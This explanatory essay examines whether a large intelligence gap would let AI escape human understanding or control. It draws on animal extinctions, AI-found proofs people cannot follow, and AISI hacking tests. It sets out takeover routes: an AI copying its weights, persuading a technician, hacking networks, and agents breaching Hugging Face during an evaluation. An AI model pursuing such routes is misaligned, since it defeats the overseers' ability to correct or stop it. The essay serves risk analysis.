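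Time is a harder problem than memory, because writing things down extends a person's memory but doesn't give them more time. If an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, the person would need about 19 years to follow a week of its reasoning at the same level of detail. In Deutsch's own account of prehistory, human ancestors had brains capable of innovation for hundreds of thousands of years, but almost nothing changed because their cultures suppressed new ideas. So even people who can understand anything in principle may not understand a threat before it kills them.

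In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn used the term "cognitive closure" for limits on understanding that no amount of time would remove. A type of mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of it. Monkeys can understand some things that rats cannot, and people can understand some things that monkeys cannot. McGinn saw no reason to think that the series ends with people. His main example was the link between the brain and consciousness. People know their experiences through introspection, which does not reveal neurons, and they know about neurons through the senses, which do not reveal experiences. McGinn argued that neither source could supply the concept that would connect the two.

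An unsolved problem is weak evidence for closure, though, because people who are stuck on a problem can't tell whether it is closed to them or merely very hard. Conitzer offers quantum physics as a sign of the limit, because people seem to have made little progress towards an intuitive understanding of it in the century since its discovery. But engineers have still used the theory to build lasers and computer chips, so if quantum physics does mark the limit of human understanding, people can do a great deal even at that limit.

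Conitzer's more general doubt is harder to answer. To be sure that people will never meet a mind as far above them as they are above ants, someone would have to know that nothing significant lies beyond what people can learn, and Conitzer does not see how anyone could be confident of that. A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that if there were something people couldn't think of, they wouldn't notice the gap. We would therefore expect a long record of things people have come to understand, and no clear case of closure, whether or not Deutsch is right.

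Another objection concerns where universality begins. In one online exchange, a critic asked whether it holds for someone with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. A sharp threshold would be odd, because for someone at that threshold, losing ten points would remove the ability to understand everything, while gaining ten would add only speed. If there is no threshold, universality comes in degrees, and some mind might have more of it than the cleverest person alive.

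Defenders have two replies. They can say that IQ tests measure how quickly people learn under ordinary conditions, and that everyone would eventually understand if they had a few centuries, though nobody can test this. Or they can say that universality belongs to humanity as a whole. Hanson argues this, pointing out that groups already understand things that no single member does. This reply is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect that any particular person, such as the official who must decide whether to switch a system off, will understand what the system is doing.

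### What the mathematics of late 2026 shows

Mathematics provides an unusually clear test of these ideas, because a proof is either right or wrong and the question usually comes from people. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It came with no version for human readers. Alpöge first explained that a written paper would exceed 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the real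 length was about 60,000 pages.

People checked the proof in a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written programs checked and accepted the proof. Two of those programs have been formally proved, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof.

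None of this explained why the hypothesis is true. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Even reading the code was impractical. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one person would need about 24 years to read all 17 million lines.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines, which would take 26 working days at the same pace. The proof had become more than two hundred times shorter in five days, although Sernau's team had an AI to help them. Length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Rubinstein notes that the team also posted a "readable" edition, which is about four times as long as the compact one.

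Rubinstein's guide for human readers gives a better idea of how far understanding had got. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it ran to 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao listed three AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were, with the Riemann proof last (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

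A second result, from 2 December, looks quite different. It concerns the invariant subspace problem. When a ball rotates, its axis stays where it is. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, a Hilbert space, must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing a transformation that doesn't. The argument takes five pages (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed it and improved its presentation, and the Lean version passed three checking programs.

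These results give considerable support to Deutsch's side. Mathematicians had failed to solve either problem for decades, yet both answers were in a language people had invented. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Tao's first impression that the Riemann proof draws on the Langlands programme, a large body of existing work that connects number theory with other branches of mathematics. The five-page paper shows that finding an argument can be far harder than following it. Neither result seems to contain a concept that humans can't understand, and people can check both, whereas ants have never been able to check human work.

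The other side can reply that mathematicians accepted the theorem before they began to look for the reasons it is true. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the work of distilling the ideas to take years. That delay does no harm in mathematics, where the explanation isn't urgent. If the 17 million lines had been a plan for running a country's power grid, somebody would have had to approve or reject it long before anyone knew why it worked. So the Riemann proof is consistent with people being able to understand everything in principle but often failing to understand it in time.

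Checking without understanding would close that gap if it worked everywhere, but it worked here because experts had already written down exactly what the proof had to show. There is no agreed formal statement of "this plan will not harm people" for a computer to check a plan against. Even in mathematics, a formal proof may not match its written description. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof could therefore be valid even if the written argument was wrong.

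AI can also help people check proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis appeared, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. This helps human oversight if the checking model is reliable and has no reason to mislead, but people would have to establish that by some other means.

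In *If math is more than proof*, the educator Grant Sanderson (2026) argues that proofs used to stand in for the real aim of mathematics, human understanding, but stop doing so when a machine can produce them without it. The mathematician Henry Cohn thinks the loss is practical as well. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that mathematicians can't just give outsiders the answers they ask for without explaining why, because people who lack the crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Even a perfectly reliable oracle would be of limited use to them, since they wouldn't know what to ask.

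### Serving people who lack the concepts

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, considers an extreme version of that problem. He supposes that people have built a superintelligent AI that does what they want, as they themselves understand it, and asks whether the result would be good, setting aside whether it is feasible. Nobody can give an example of an option that people could never think of, so he puts humans in the AI's place and ants in the place of people. He writes a series of imaginary memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with themselves, so that these humans do what the ants would want in the ants' own terms.

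In the simplest memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear any anteater that comes near. Killing one gives them deep satisfaction. When an infectious disease arrives, they have never studied anything like it and have no idea what to do.

In another memoir, the humans have more freedom and use it to farm anteaters on a significant fraction of the land. They release each animal right next to a colony and then spear it, because this gives them the most satisfaction. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first, which saddens the humans, but the arrangement is worthwhile on average. Conitzer compares this with the familiar stories in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the world into paperclips. Readers of those stories can immediately see what went wrong with the instruction, but the ants could never have foreseen an anteater farm, and no one could explain one to them afterwards.

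The obvious remedy is to restrict what the humans may do, and Conitzer considers several restrictions in a case where a fungus has infected the ants. In one version, the humans have identified the fungus in their spare time, but they may only do their old jobs for the ants, building bridges and killing predators. As colonies collapse, the humans have fewer bridges to build and more time for study. In another, they may only pass on information, like an AI allowed only to answer questions. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infection to them. In a third, they may act on what they know, but only in ways the ants could recognise. They lead sick ants away from the nest, which helps for a while, but they may not use an antifungal treatment because it is too far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies die.

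The rule that prevents the farms also prevents the medicine. In Conitzer's last memoir, humans try to avoid this problem by working out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. An ant that could have an opinion about this would no longer be much like an ant, so there may be no answer to what the ants would want. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants, and the ants would have lost control of the decision.

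These stories assume a gap like the one between ants and humans, so they can't be evidence that AI will create one. Unlike ants, people can also ask for things in general terms, including protection from dangers they have never heard of. In 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to isolate travellers from places with plague, some five centuries before anyone identified the bacterium. Its rulers knew nothing of germ theory, but they wanted to keep the sickness out and could see the sense in a policy against it.

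General requests don't fully solve the problem, however, because somebody has to judge whether the result meets them. A person can ask an AI to avoid anything people would object to if they understood it, but then has to take the AI's word that it complied. This difficulty arises even when people are capable of understanding a plan, if that would take them ten years and they have a day to approve it. They can allow only what they can follow in the time available, and give up much of the benefit, or they can allow more on trust. Conitzer's dilemma therefore remains in a milder form even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle.

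### Smaller gaps that could still be dangerous

Conitzer suspects that many researchers working on controlling advanced AI have in mind a weaker gap than the one in the memoirs, and he lists several weaker versions. In the mildest, AI is smarter than people at everything, but not by much. It understands each subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime's study, or as people could after a few generations of work, so people could still usefully weigh in on its decisions with effort and help. Conitzer doubts that evolution has already brought humans near the top of the range of intelligence, given how recently they appeared. He finds it more plausible that language and culture could keep extending what humans understand, a view close to Vinding's, but he isn't persuaded that they could extend it to everything important.

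A gap might also be huge in some abilities and absent in others, which Conitzer thinks is more realistic. Such an AI might suddenly release an organism that kills everyone, even though it could not devise a truly new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. Or AI might be a shallow imitator that makes odd mistakes and understands little, but works at such speed and scale that it threatens people anyway. An AI that was not superintelligent might be able to build one that was. The urgent task would then be to stop it from doing so by accident or at someone's request.

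In the last case on the list, an AI might far exceed people intellectually and still have no access to what it is like to be human. People would then know something important that the AI did not, and alignment would largely mean conveying that knowledge to it.

Conitzer's objection to current alignment methods applies much less to these weaker gaps, and he thinks the methods may be well suited to some of them. But he also thinks several of these gaps probably carry existential risks. If the ant comparison fails, people lose one reason for fear, that they could never grasp what was happening to them, but they could still be outmatched. For instance, virologists might understand the organism in Conitzer's example perfectly well and still need a few more months than they had.

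## What has happened to less intelligent species beside humans

Humans have always lived among less intelligent species, so the ant and gorilla comparisons can serve as evidence as well as illustration. If a large intelligence gap is dangerous for the less intelligent species, humans should have harmed other animals, and the least intelligent animals should have suffered most.

### Ants, gorillas and the rest

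Ants are doing well by most measures. Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, combined 489 studies from every continent and estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or 2.5 million for each person. Together they contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, which is a fifth as much as people contain and more than all wild birds and mammals combined. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimated that insects and their relatives in the soil have a dry mass of about 200 million tonnes. Ants make up a tenth of that, and since roughly half of dry mass is carbon, they would contain about 10 million tonnes of carbon, close to the first estimate. Neither study shows whether ants have declined, because nobody counted them before people began clearing forests.

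Gorillas are doing badly. There are about 360,000 western gorillas and possibly fewer than 10,000 eastern ones, according to *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics*. Grauer's gorilla, one of the two kinds of eastern gorilla, declined by at least 77 per cent in one generation, or about 20 years. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* links the loss to general insecurity and poaching by armed militias.

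People probably drove many large animals to extinction long before they had guns. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) concludes that people were the main cause, though some researchers still attribute more of the losses to climate. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) tested both explanations against the 351 mammal species known to have died out in the past 126,000 years. A model based only on the size of the human population reproduced the losses with 96 per cent accuracy. A model based only on global temperature was 64 per cent accurate, hardly better than the 59 per cent for a model with a constant extinction rate. The large species that survived also became much rarer. *Worldwide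 Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the genomes of 139 of them to estimate that the total number of large animals has fallen by more than 90 per cent in 50,000 years.

The biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens analysed 912 extinctions recorded since 1500 and found that the extinction rate peaked about a century ago and has since declined (Stolte (2025), *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). Many more species are threatened. In July 2026, the Red List, the standard international catalogue of threatened species, rated 49,505 of the 175,909 species it covered, or 28 per cent, as at elevated risk (Fräßdorf (2026), *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*).

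Domesticated animals have multiplied while wild mammals have declined. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2025) puts wild mammals at only 60 million. Cattle alone outweigh people, according to Our World in Data.

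Neanderthals had the smallest disadvantage in intelligence, if they had one. Their brains were as large as those of modern humans, and they used fire and made complex tools. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe. Modern humans may have had better tools, wider social networks or a larger population. Neanderthal groups were so small that inbreeding and bad luck might have wiped them out even without competition from modern humans. Some had children with modern humans, and most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA. Whatever the cause, Neanderthals disappeared even though there is no sign that modern humans exceeded them in intelligence by as much as people exceed ants.

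### Whether a wider gap brings more harm

Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted the genera (groups of closely related species) that have died out since 1500 and found that losses roughly decreased from mammals down to insects. If human indifference were what made an intelligence gap dangerous, losses should have increased in that direction, because people seem to care less about animals that are further below them in intelligence. Charities campaign for gorillas, for example, but few people care when an ant dies.

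| Group | Genera extinct since 1500 | Share of genera |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 21 | 1.6% |
| Birds | 37 | 1.6% |
| Molluscs | 13 | 0.77% |
| Amphibians | 1 | 0.18% |
| Lizards and snakes | 2 | 0.17% |
| Insects | 4 | 0.16% |
| Ray-finned fishes | 4 | 0.08% |

For molluscs and insects, the shares cover only genera in which conservationists have assessed at least one species. These are a small part of all genera in these groups, 3 per cent for insects and their relatives. Undescribed species can also die out unnoticed.

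Counting species instead of genera makes the contrast disappear. *This is the way the world ends* gives 384 extinct species among 27,363 assessed invertebrates, or 1.40 per cent. Andermann and colleagues list 80 mammals lost since 1500, out of roughly 5,780, or 1.38 per cent. The true invertebrate share could be lower, because assessors may have concentrated on species they already knew to be in danger, or higher, because of unnoticed losses. The figures give no sign that harm increases with the intelligence gap, but they can't establish that animals far below humans in intelligence are safer than animals closer to humans.

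It is more informative to compare animals that are about equally far from humans in intelligence, such as the ants of Fiji. *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (Liu, Sarnat and colleagues, 2025) used the genomes of collected specimens to work out which ant populations had grown and which had shrunk. Of the species found only in Fiji, 79 per cent are in decline. The decline began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the past 300. The ants that people brought with them, however, are "exploding in population", according to OIST's *Island ant communities show signs of ‘insect apocalypse’*. The native species in decline were mainly those most sensitive to habitat disturbance.

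Competition for habitat predicts an animal's fate better than its intelligence does. Schultheiss and colleagues found the least ant activity in urban green spaces, about a sixth of the level in savannas. Saban and Wiens found that habitat loss was the main cause of extinctions on continents, while on islands the main cause was more often the rats, pigs and goats that people had brought.

How a species fares also depends on its value as prey. People in Central Africa ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, according to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*. That is more than half the estimated weight of all the mammals in the region's forests in 2000. A gorilla is worth hunting, while few people would bother to hunt an ant. Gorillas also replace their dead much more slowly, because a mother usually has one infant at a time and waits about four years for the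 next, whereas an ant queen may lay thousands of eggs.

Animals also did better when they had time to adapt to humans. Mammals in Africa and Eurasia had evolved alongside earlier kinds of human, perhaps for millions of years. Andermann and colleagues found fewer extinctions there than in Australia and the Americas, where modern humans were an unfamiliar predator. The intelligence gap between people and animals was presumably no larger in Australia than in Africa.

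A species can be protected because living animals are useful to humans, though it often survives in altered form. The Indian aurochs, a wild ox, survived only as domestic cattle. This protection lasts only as long as the species remains useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. Ants might also be useful to humans, but people can't communicate tasks to them.

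Large animals tend to be more intelligent than small ones, but they also breed more slowly and provide more meat. We therefore can't tell from the extinctions of large mammals whether being close to humans in intelligence is dangerous in itself.

By most of these measures, people resemble gorillas more than ants. People are large, breed slowly, and live on the land that is easiest to build on. An AI would have no reason to hunt them for food, and they would be useful to it, at least at first. But if it came to compete with them for land and energy, the success of ants would give little reason to expect people to do as well.

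A thriving group can also suffer an enormous number of deaths. If each of eight billion people killed a thousand ants a year, they would kill eight trillion, or 0.04 per cent of the ants alive. The same rate among people would mean more than three million deaths a year. Cattle have been more successful than their wild ancestors, but farmers decide when almost all of them breed and die. Humanity could survive as ants or cattle have and still suffer a catastrophe.

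### How AI differs from a rival species

Carlsmith thinks the most important weakness in the comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of the process that produces AI. The same is true of gorillas. Dogs show how much such control can achieve, since people turned wolves into mostly obedient companions by choosing which animals bred. But the breeders were more intelligent than the wolves and could usually tell when a puppy was dangerous. No species has ever shaped another that became more intelligent than itself. Carlsmith also warns that some control may not be enough, and finds the parallel between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Both processes select for results without directly choosing what the resulting agent wants. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but many humans use contraception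 to avoid having children.

Another difference is that AI did not evolve by natural selection. People inherited hunger, fear and rivalry from ancestors who needed them to survive, and an AI without these drives might have no interest in territory or status. That is a real reason for hope. However, Fiji's ants declined because people wanted to farm the land, not because people felt any rivalry with them, and an AI with a large enough project would also need land and energy, whatever its feelings. AI does undergo a kind of selection, since developers keep the models that perform best and discard the others. This favours models that are useful to people, or at least seem useful during testing.

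Human dominance came from culture and cooperation as well as individual intelligence. Andermann and colleagues estimate that mammals now die out about 1,700 times as fast as they did 126,000 years ago, and that the rate rose in four steps, the last less than two centuries ago. Human brains barely changed between the first step and the last, but the number of people and the knowledge they shared both grew. Carlsmith notes that a single human without education or help would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Conquests among humans are further evidence that groups with the same kind of brain can differ greatly in power.

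This objection undermines the idea that a better brain is enough. It is a weaker objection to the fear of AI, because AIs can also cooperate and build on what others know. Modern humans had to accumulate their knowledge over thousands of generations, while a language model starts with much of what people have written. Anders Sandberg, whom Eden quotes, attributes the human lead over other apes to "a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination". If that is right, a small advantage can matter a great deal once it lets knowledge build up. Carlsmith adds that companies and other human organisations depend on human abilities and, in important ways, follow human values; an organisation made up entirely of AIs need not do either.

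### The mother and the baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, offered a counterexample to the gorilla analogy. He said the only model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He suggested that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, because he thought they would not be able to keep a more intelligent system submissive.

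A baby gets its way because of what its mother wants. Its crying works because evolution has made mothers find the sound hard to ignore. A mother also shares half her baby's genes, and usually has relatives and neighbours who would step in if she neglected it. These conditions would not automatically hold between humans and an AI. Even human mothers sometimes fail to care for their babies, and mothers in many other species routinely abandon weak offspring.

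A baby also has only limited control over its mother. It can make her get up at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it is vaccinated, often despite its protests. People with that much influence over a superintelligence might be very well looked after. But they would still have lost the autonomy that Russell's gorilla problem is about, and unlike a baby, they might never outgrow their dependence.

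Other species provide examples besides babies. A fungus with no brain can make an ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto it before the ant dies. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes a reed warbler's eggs out of the nest, and the warbler then feeds it for weeks. In all these cases, the weaker party acts on the mechanisms that produce the stronger one's behaviour. Developers have far more direct access to those mechanisms in an AI than a baby has in its mother, because they train the system. Hinton's example disproves the claim that a less intelligent party can never get its way. But evolution had millions of years and many failed attempts to produce reliable mothers, and developers may have much less room for error.

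### How far the record can move a probability

Any estimate of the risk to people based on the fate of other species depends on which cases are counted, a difficulty philosophers call the reference-class problem. Since 1500, 1.4 per cent of mammal species have been lost. Among plant-eating mammals of a tonne or more, the figure is 81 per cent over a much longer period. It is 100 per cent for the other kinds of human that once lived at the same time as modern humans, and zero for cattle, sheep and pigs. Someone who classes AI with machines can add that no machine has ever taken control from its makers.

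The choice of outcome matters just as much. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) measures success by how long a lineage lasts. By that standard, horseshoe crabs, at more than 450 million years, have done far better than humans, at about 300,000. But horseshoe crabs spent nearly all that time with no humans around, so their endurance is poor evidence of how a species fares beside a much more intelligent one. If the outcome is loss of control instead of extinction, less intelligent species have done much worse, since people could now wipe out almost any large wild land animal.

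Gorillas are a better reference class for people facing AI than horseshoe crabs, if only because gorillas have to live alongside a more capable species. But even a sensible reference class may be a poor guide to the future. Saban and Wiens found that past extinctions are weak predictors of which groups of plants and animals are at risk today, because the main causes have changed. If five centuries of human dealings with animals are a poor guide to the next century, we can't use them to put a precise figure on the risk to people from AI.

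The 351 extinct mammals are also much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because one species, modern humans, contributed to most of these extinctions. As evidence of what a far more intelligent party does with its advantage, they are closer to one case than to 351. If someone counted each extinction separately, and each made a general danger from intelligence gaps just 1.05 times as likely relative to the alternative, the 351 together would multiply the odds by about 27 million, enough to make almost anyone certain.

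One case can still change a probability. Let H be the hypothesis that a party far more intelligent than its neighbours usually ends up in control of them. By Bayes' rule, the odds on H after seeing the evidence are

odds before × P(evidence | H) / P(evidence | not H).

If the rise of humans was three times as likely given H as without it, someone who gave H a 5 per cent probability should raise it to about 14 per cent, while someone who gave it one in ten thousand should raise it only to about three in ten thousand. The factor of three is an illustration, but the rise of humans is a single case that differs from AI in many ways, so it could hardly justify a factor of hundreds. Most people also knew what had happened to gorillas before they formed an opinion about AI, so their starting probability may already include this evidence.

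The animal record is better evidence of what happens once one side has power. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, had fallen to about 300 animals by the end of the 1970s, largely because of foxes and cats that people had introduced for other reasons. After people began to control the predators and breed numbats in captivity, the population recovered to between 2,000 and 3,000, according to Fräßdorf. In Europe, wolf numbers have risen more than eighteenfold since the 1960s, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater human tolerance. Both populations grew even though the intelligence gap between them and people had not narrowed.

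## Whether greater intelligence brings decisive power

The gap argument assumes that a large lead in intelligence would give an AI the kind of power over people that people have over wolves and numbats. Power here means the ability to change the world as one wants, even when others resist. Intelligence can produce a plan, but carrying it out also takes means such as money, machines, followers or the legal right to give orders.

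This distinction between capability and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence, and they think the idea of superintelligence fails once one separates capability from power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, traces the disagreement to whether greater capability leads to greater power. People who fear superintelligence expect that it does, so they concentrate on keeping control of powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that it does, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. They also rely on ordinary engineering measures such as audits, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a program access only to what its task requires.

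Power that comes from tools still depends partly on intelligence, because somebody had to work out how to make the tools. People can lift more than gorillas can because people have cranes, and they have cranes because they are more intelligent. But building a crane also takes steel, a workshop and permission. So the premise about power depends on whether a very intelligent AI could get the resources and permission to carry out its designs.

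### Routes from intelligence to power

An AI might gain decisive power through research, by inventing a weapon or a product that everyone wants. Critics reply that experiments take time. Suppose that thinking takes up 30 per cent of a drug project, and growing cells and watching patients take up the rest. Even an infinitely fast thinker would need 70 per cent of the usual time, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of gaps in the usual argument for existential risk, suggests that science might speed up enormously only where thinking was the main bottleneck, which excludes medicine. However, a better thinker might need fewer experiments, and research on software or cryptography involves little waiting.

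Katja Grace also warns against comparing one machine with one person and then crediting the machine with what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann would therefore not design and build better weapons on its own. Grace makes an exception for problems that depend on the best single mind. If no person can solve such a problem, humanity can't either, so an AI slightly ahead of the best mathematician could be ahead of everyone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks like an example, although a mathematician worked on it with the AI.

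An AI could also earn money by trading or writing software, and spend it on computing time or people's services. But the proceeds of an AI's work normally go to its owners, as Grace points out, and people can refuse to let AIs hold property, vote or trade as people do. Earnings also buy only what is already for sale. A worker twice as clever as anyone else can buy more of the existing technology, but not technology that is twice as good. An AI might get around its lack of legal rights by controlling an account in someone else's name, but fraudsters often do this and few have come close to controlling a country.

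An AI that obtained its own weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) could copy itself, which no human schemer can do, and run on any suitable hardware it could reach. Each running copy needs chips and electricity, which people own and can cut off, though that may be harder than it sounds. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that switching off one known machine doesn't help if other copies are still running. People would need to find the copies, see what they were doing, have the authority to stop them, and have another way to get essential work done. The total amount of thinking matters too. Grace guesses that a set of AIs only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while a set as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

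An AI without a body could act by persuading people to do things for it. Grace expects persuasion to have limits because people adapt, so they would soon learn to resist much better advertisements. She imagines AIs that speak very persuasively but gain little because everybody knows their goals. This resistance offers some protection against an AI that has to win over the public, but less against one that needs only a single laboratory technician or system administrator. That AI could approach thousands of them and succeed even if nearly all refused.

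The limits of prediction also limit strategy. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Grace thinks the world may be similar, so that plans could become only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty made them unworkable. But a strategist can win by responding to events better than the opponent does, without predicting the distant future, and Grace lists competitive tasks among those where machines probably have the most room to surpass people.

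The last route needs the least intelligence, because people may simply give an AI authority. Grace argues that distrust works against this, since employers who can't verify what an AI values have a reason to prefer people or simpler tools for jobs where betrayal would do serious harm. This reason weakens if a competitor who takes the risk does much better. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people can keep a formal right to take back control of a decision after they have lost the knowledge or staff to make it themselves. Requiring a human to approve each decision offers little protection unless that person has time to examine it and can refuse in practice.

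### Hacking and the people who defend against it

The best recent evidence on any of these routes concerns hacking and comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

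The models started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details for it. Their task was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the company's research systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models received only this objective. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

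Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no real users. Most importantly, it ran automated protection on its computers but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.

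A security team that monitors a network can stop most attacks even if attackers can usually find a way in. If a network has 200 independent weaknesses and its owners have a 99 per cent chance of closing each one, the chance that they close them all is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. An attacker good enough to find any open weakness will usually get in. But if the break-in takes 20 steps and defenders have a 10 per cent chance of noticing each one, the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, and a skilled intruder would try to make each step harder to notice.

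Real defenders differ greatly in how well they respond to attacks. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA described simulated attacks by its human testers on two organisations that run critical infrastructure. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the testers got deep into both networks, but only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a water facility quickly isolated the attack, while a government organisation didn't act on the alerts it received.

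Defenders can use AI as well. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes how the British government is exploring frontier models for its own cyber defence, partly because tests in artificial environments are a limited guide to real ones. AI attacks have also reached real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But even complete control of a network falls far short of decisive power, because the owners can disconnect it unless they depend on it too much to do so.

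### Gradual progress and rival AIs

Yann LeCun has argued in talks and interviews that neither a sudden takeover nor a lone all-powerful machine is realistic. He expects AI to improve step by step, reaching something like the intelligence of a cat before that of a person, with engineers correcting faults along the way. If somebody builds a dangerous system, he argues, other people will have defensive AIs that are just as good and have more resources behind them.

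Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, cite a similar argument about correction from a conversation with the researcher Rohin Shah. The argument is that AI systems will probably fail in minor ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will presumably learn from the minor failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast progress will be, and that even a "soft" takeoff of ten or twenty years would be short for such a large change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that AI would not be an ordinary technology even if it affected society slowly.

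In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, models were breaking into the hardened one. This progress came in steps, as LeCun expects, but a large organisation can easily take longer than eight months to replace its old computers. Gradual progress also helps only if the small failures resemble the large ones, and a system that behaved well while people could still stop it would provide no small failures to learn from.

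LeCun's point about rivals has some support. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closer to the best models in its cyber tests than in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. The report cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the latest jumps. If the gap stays small, any one AI will probably have comparable rivals. But attackers can download the same models, and defence is sometimes harder than attack. For example, a laboratory can make a virus faster than health services can vaccinate a population.

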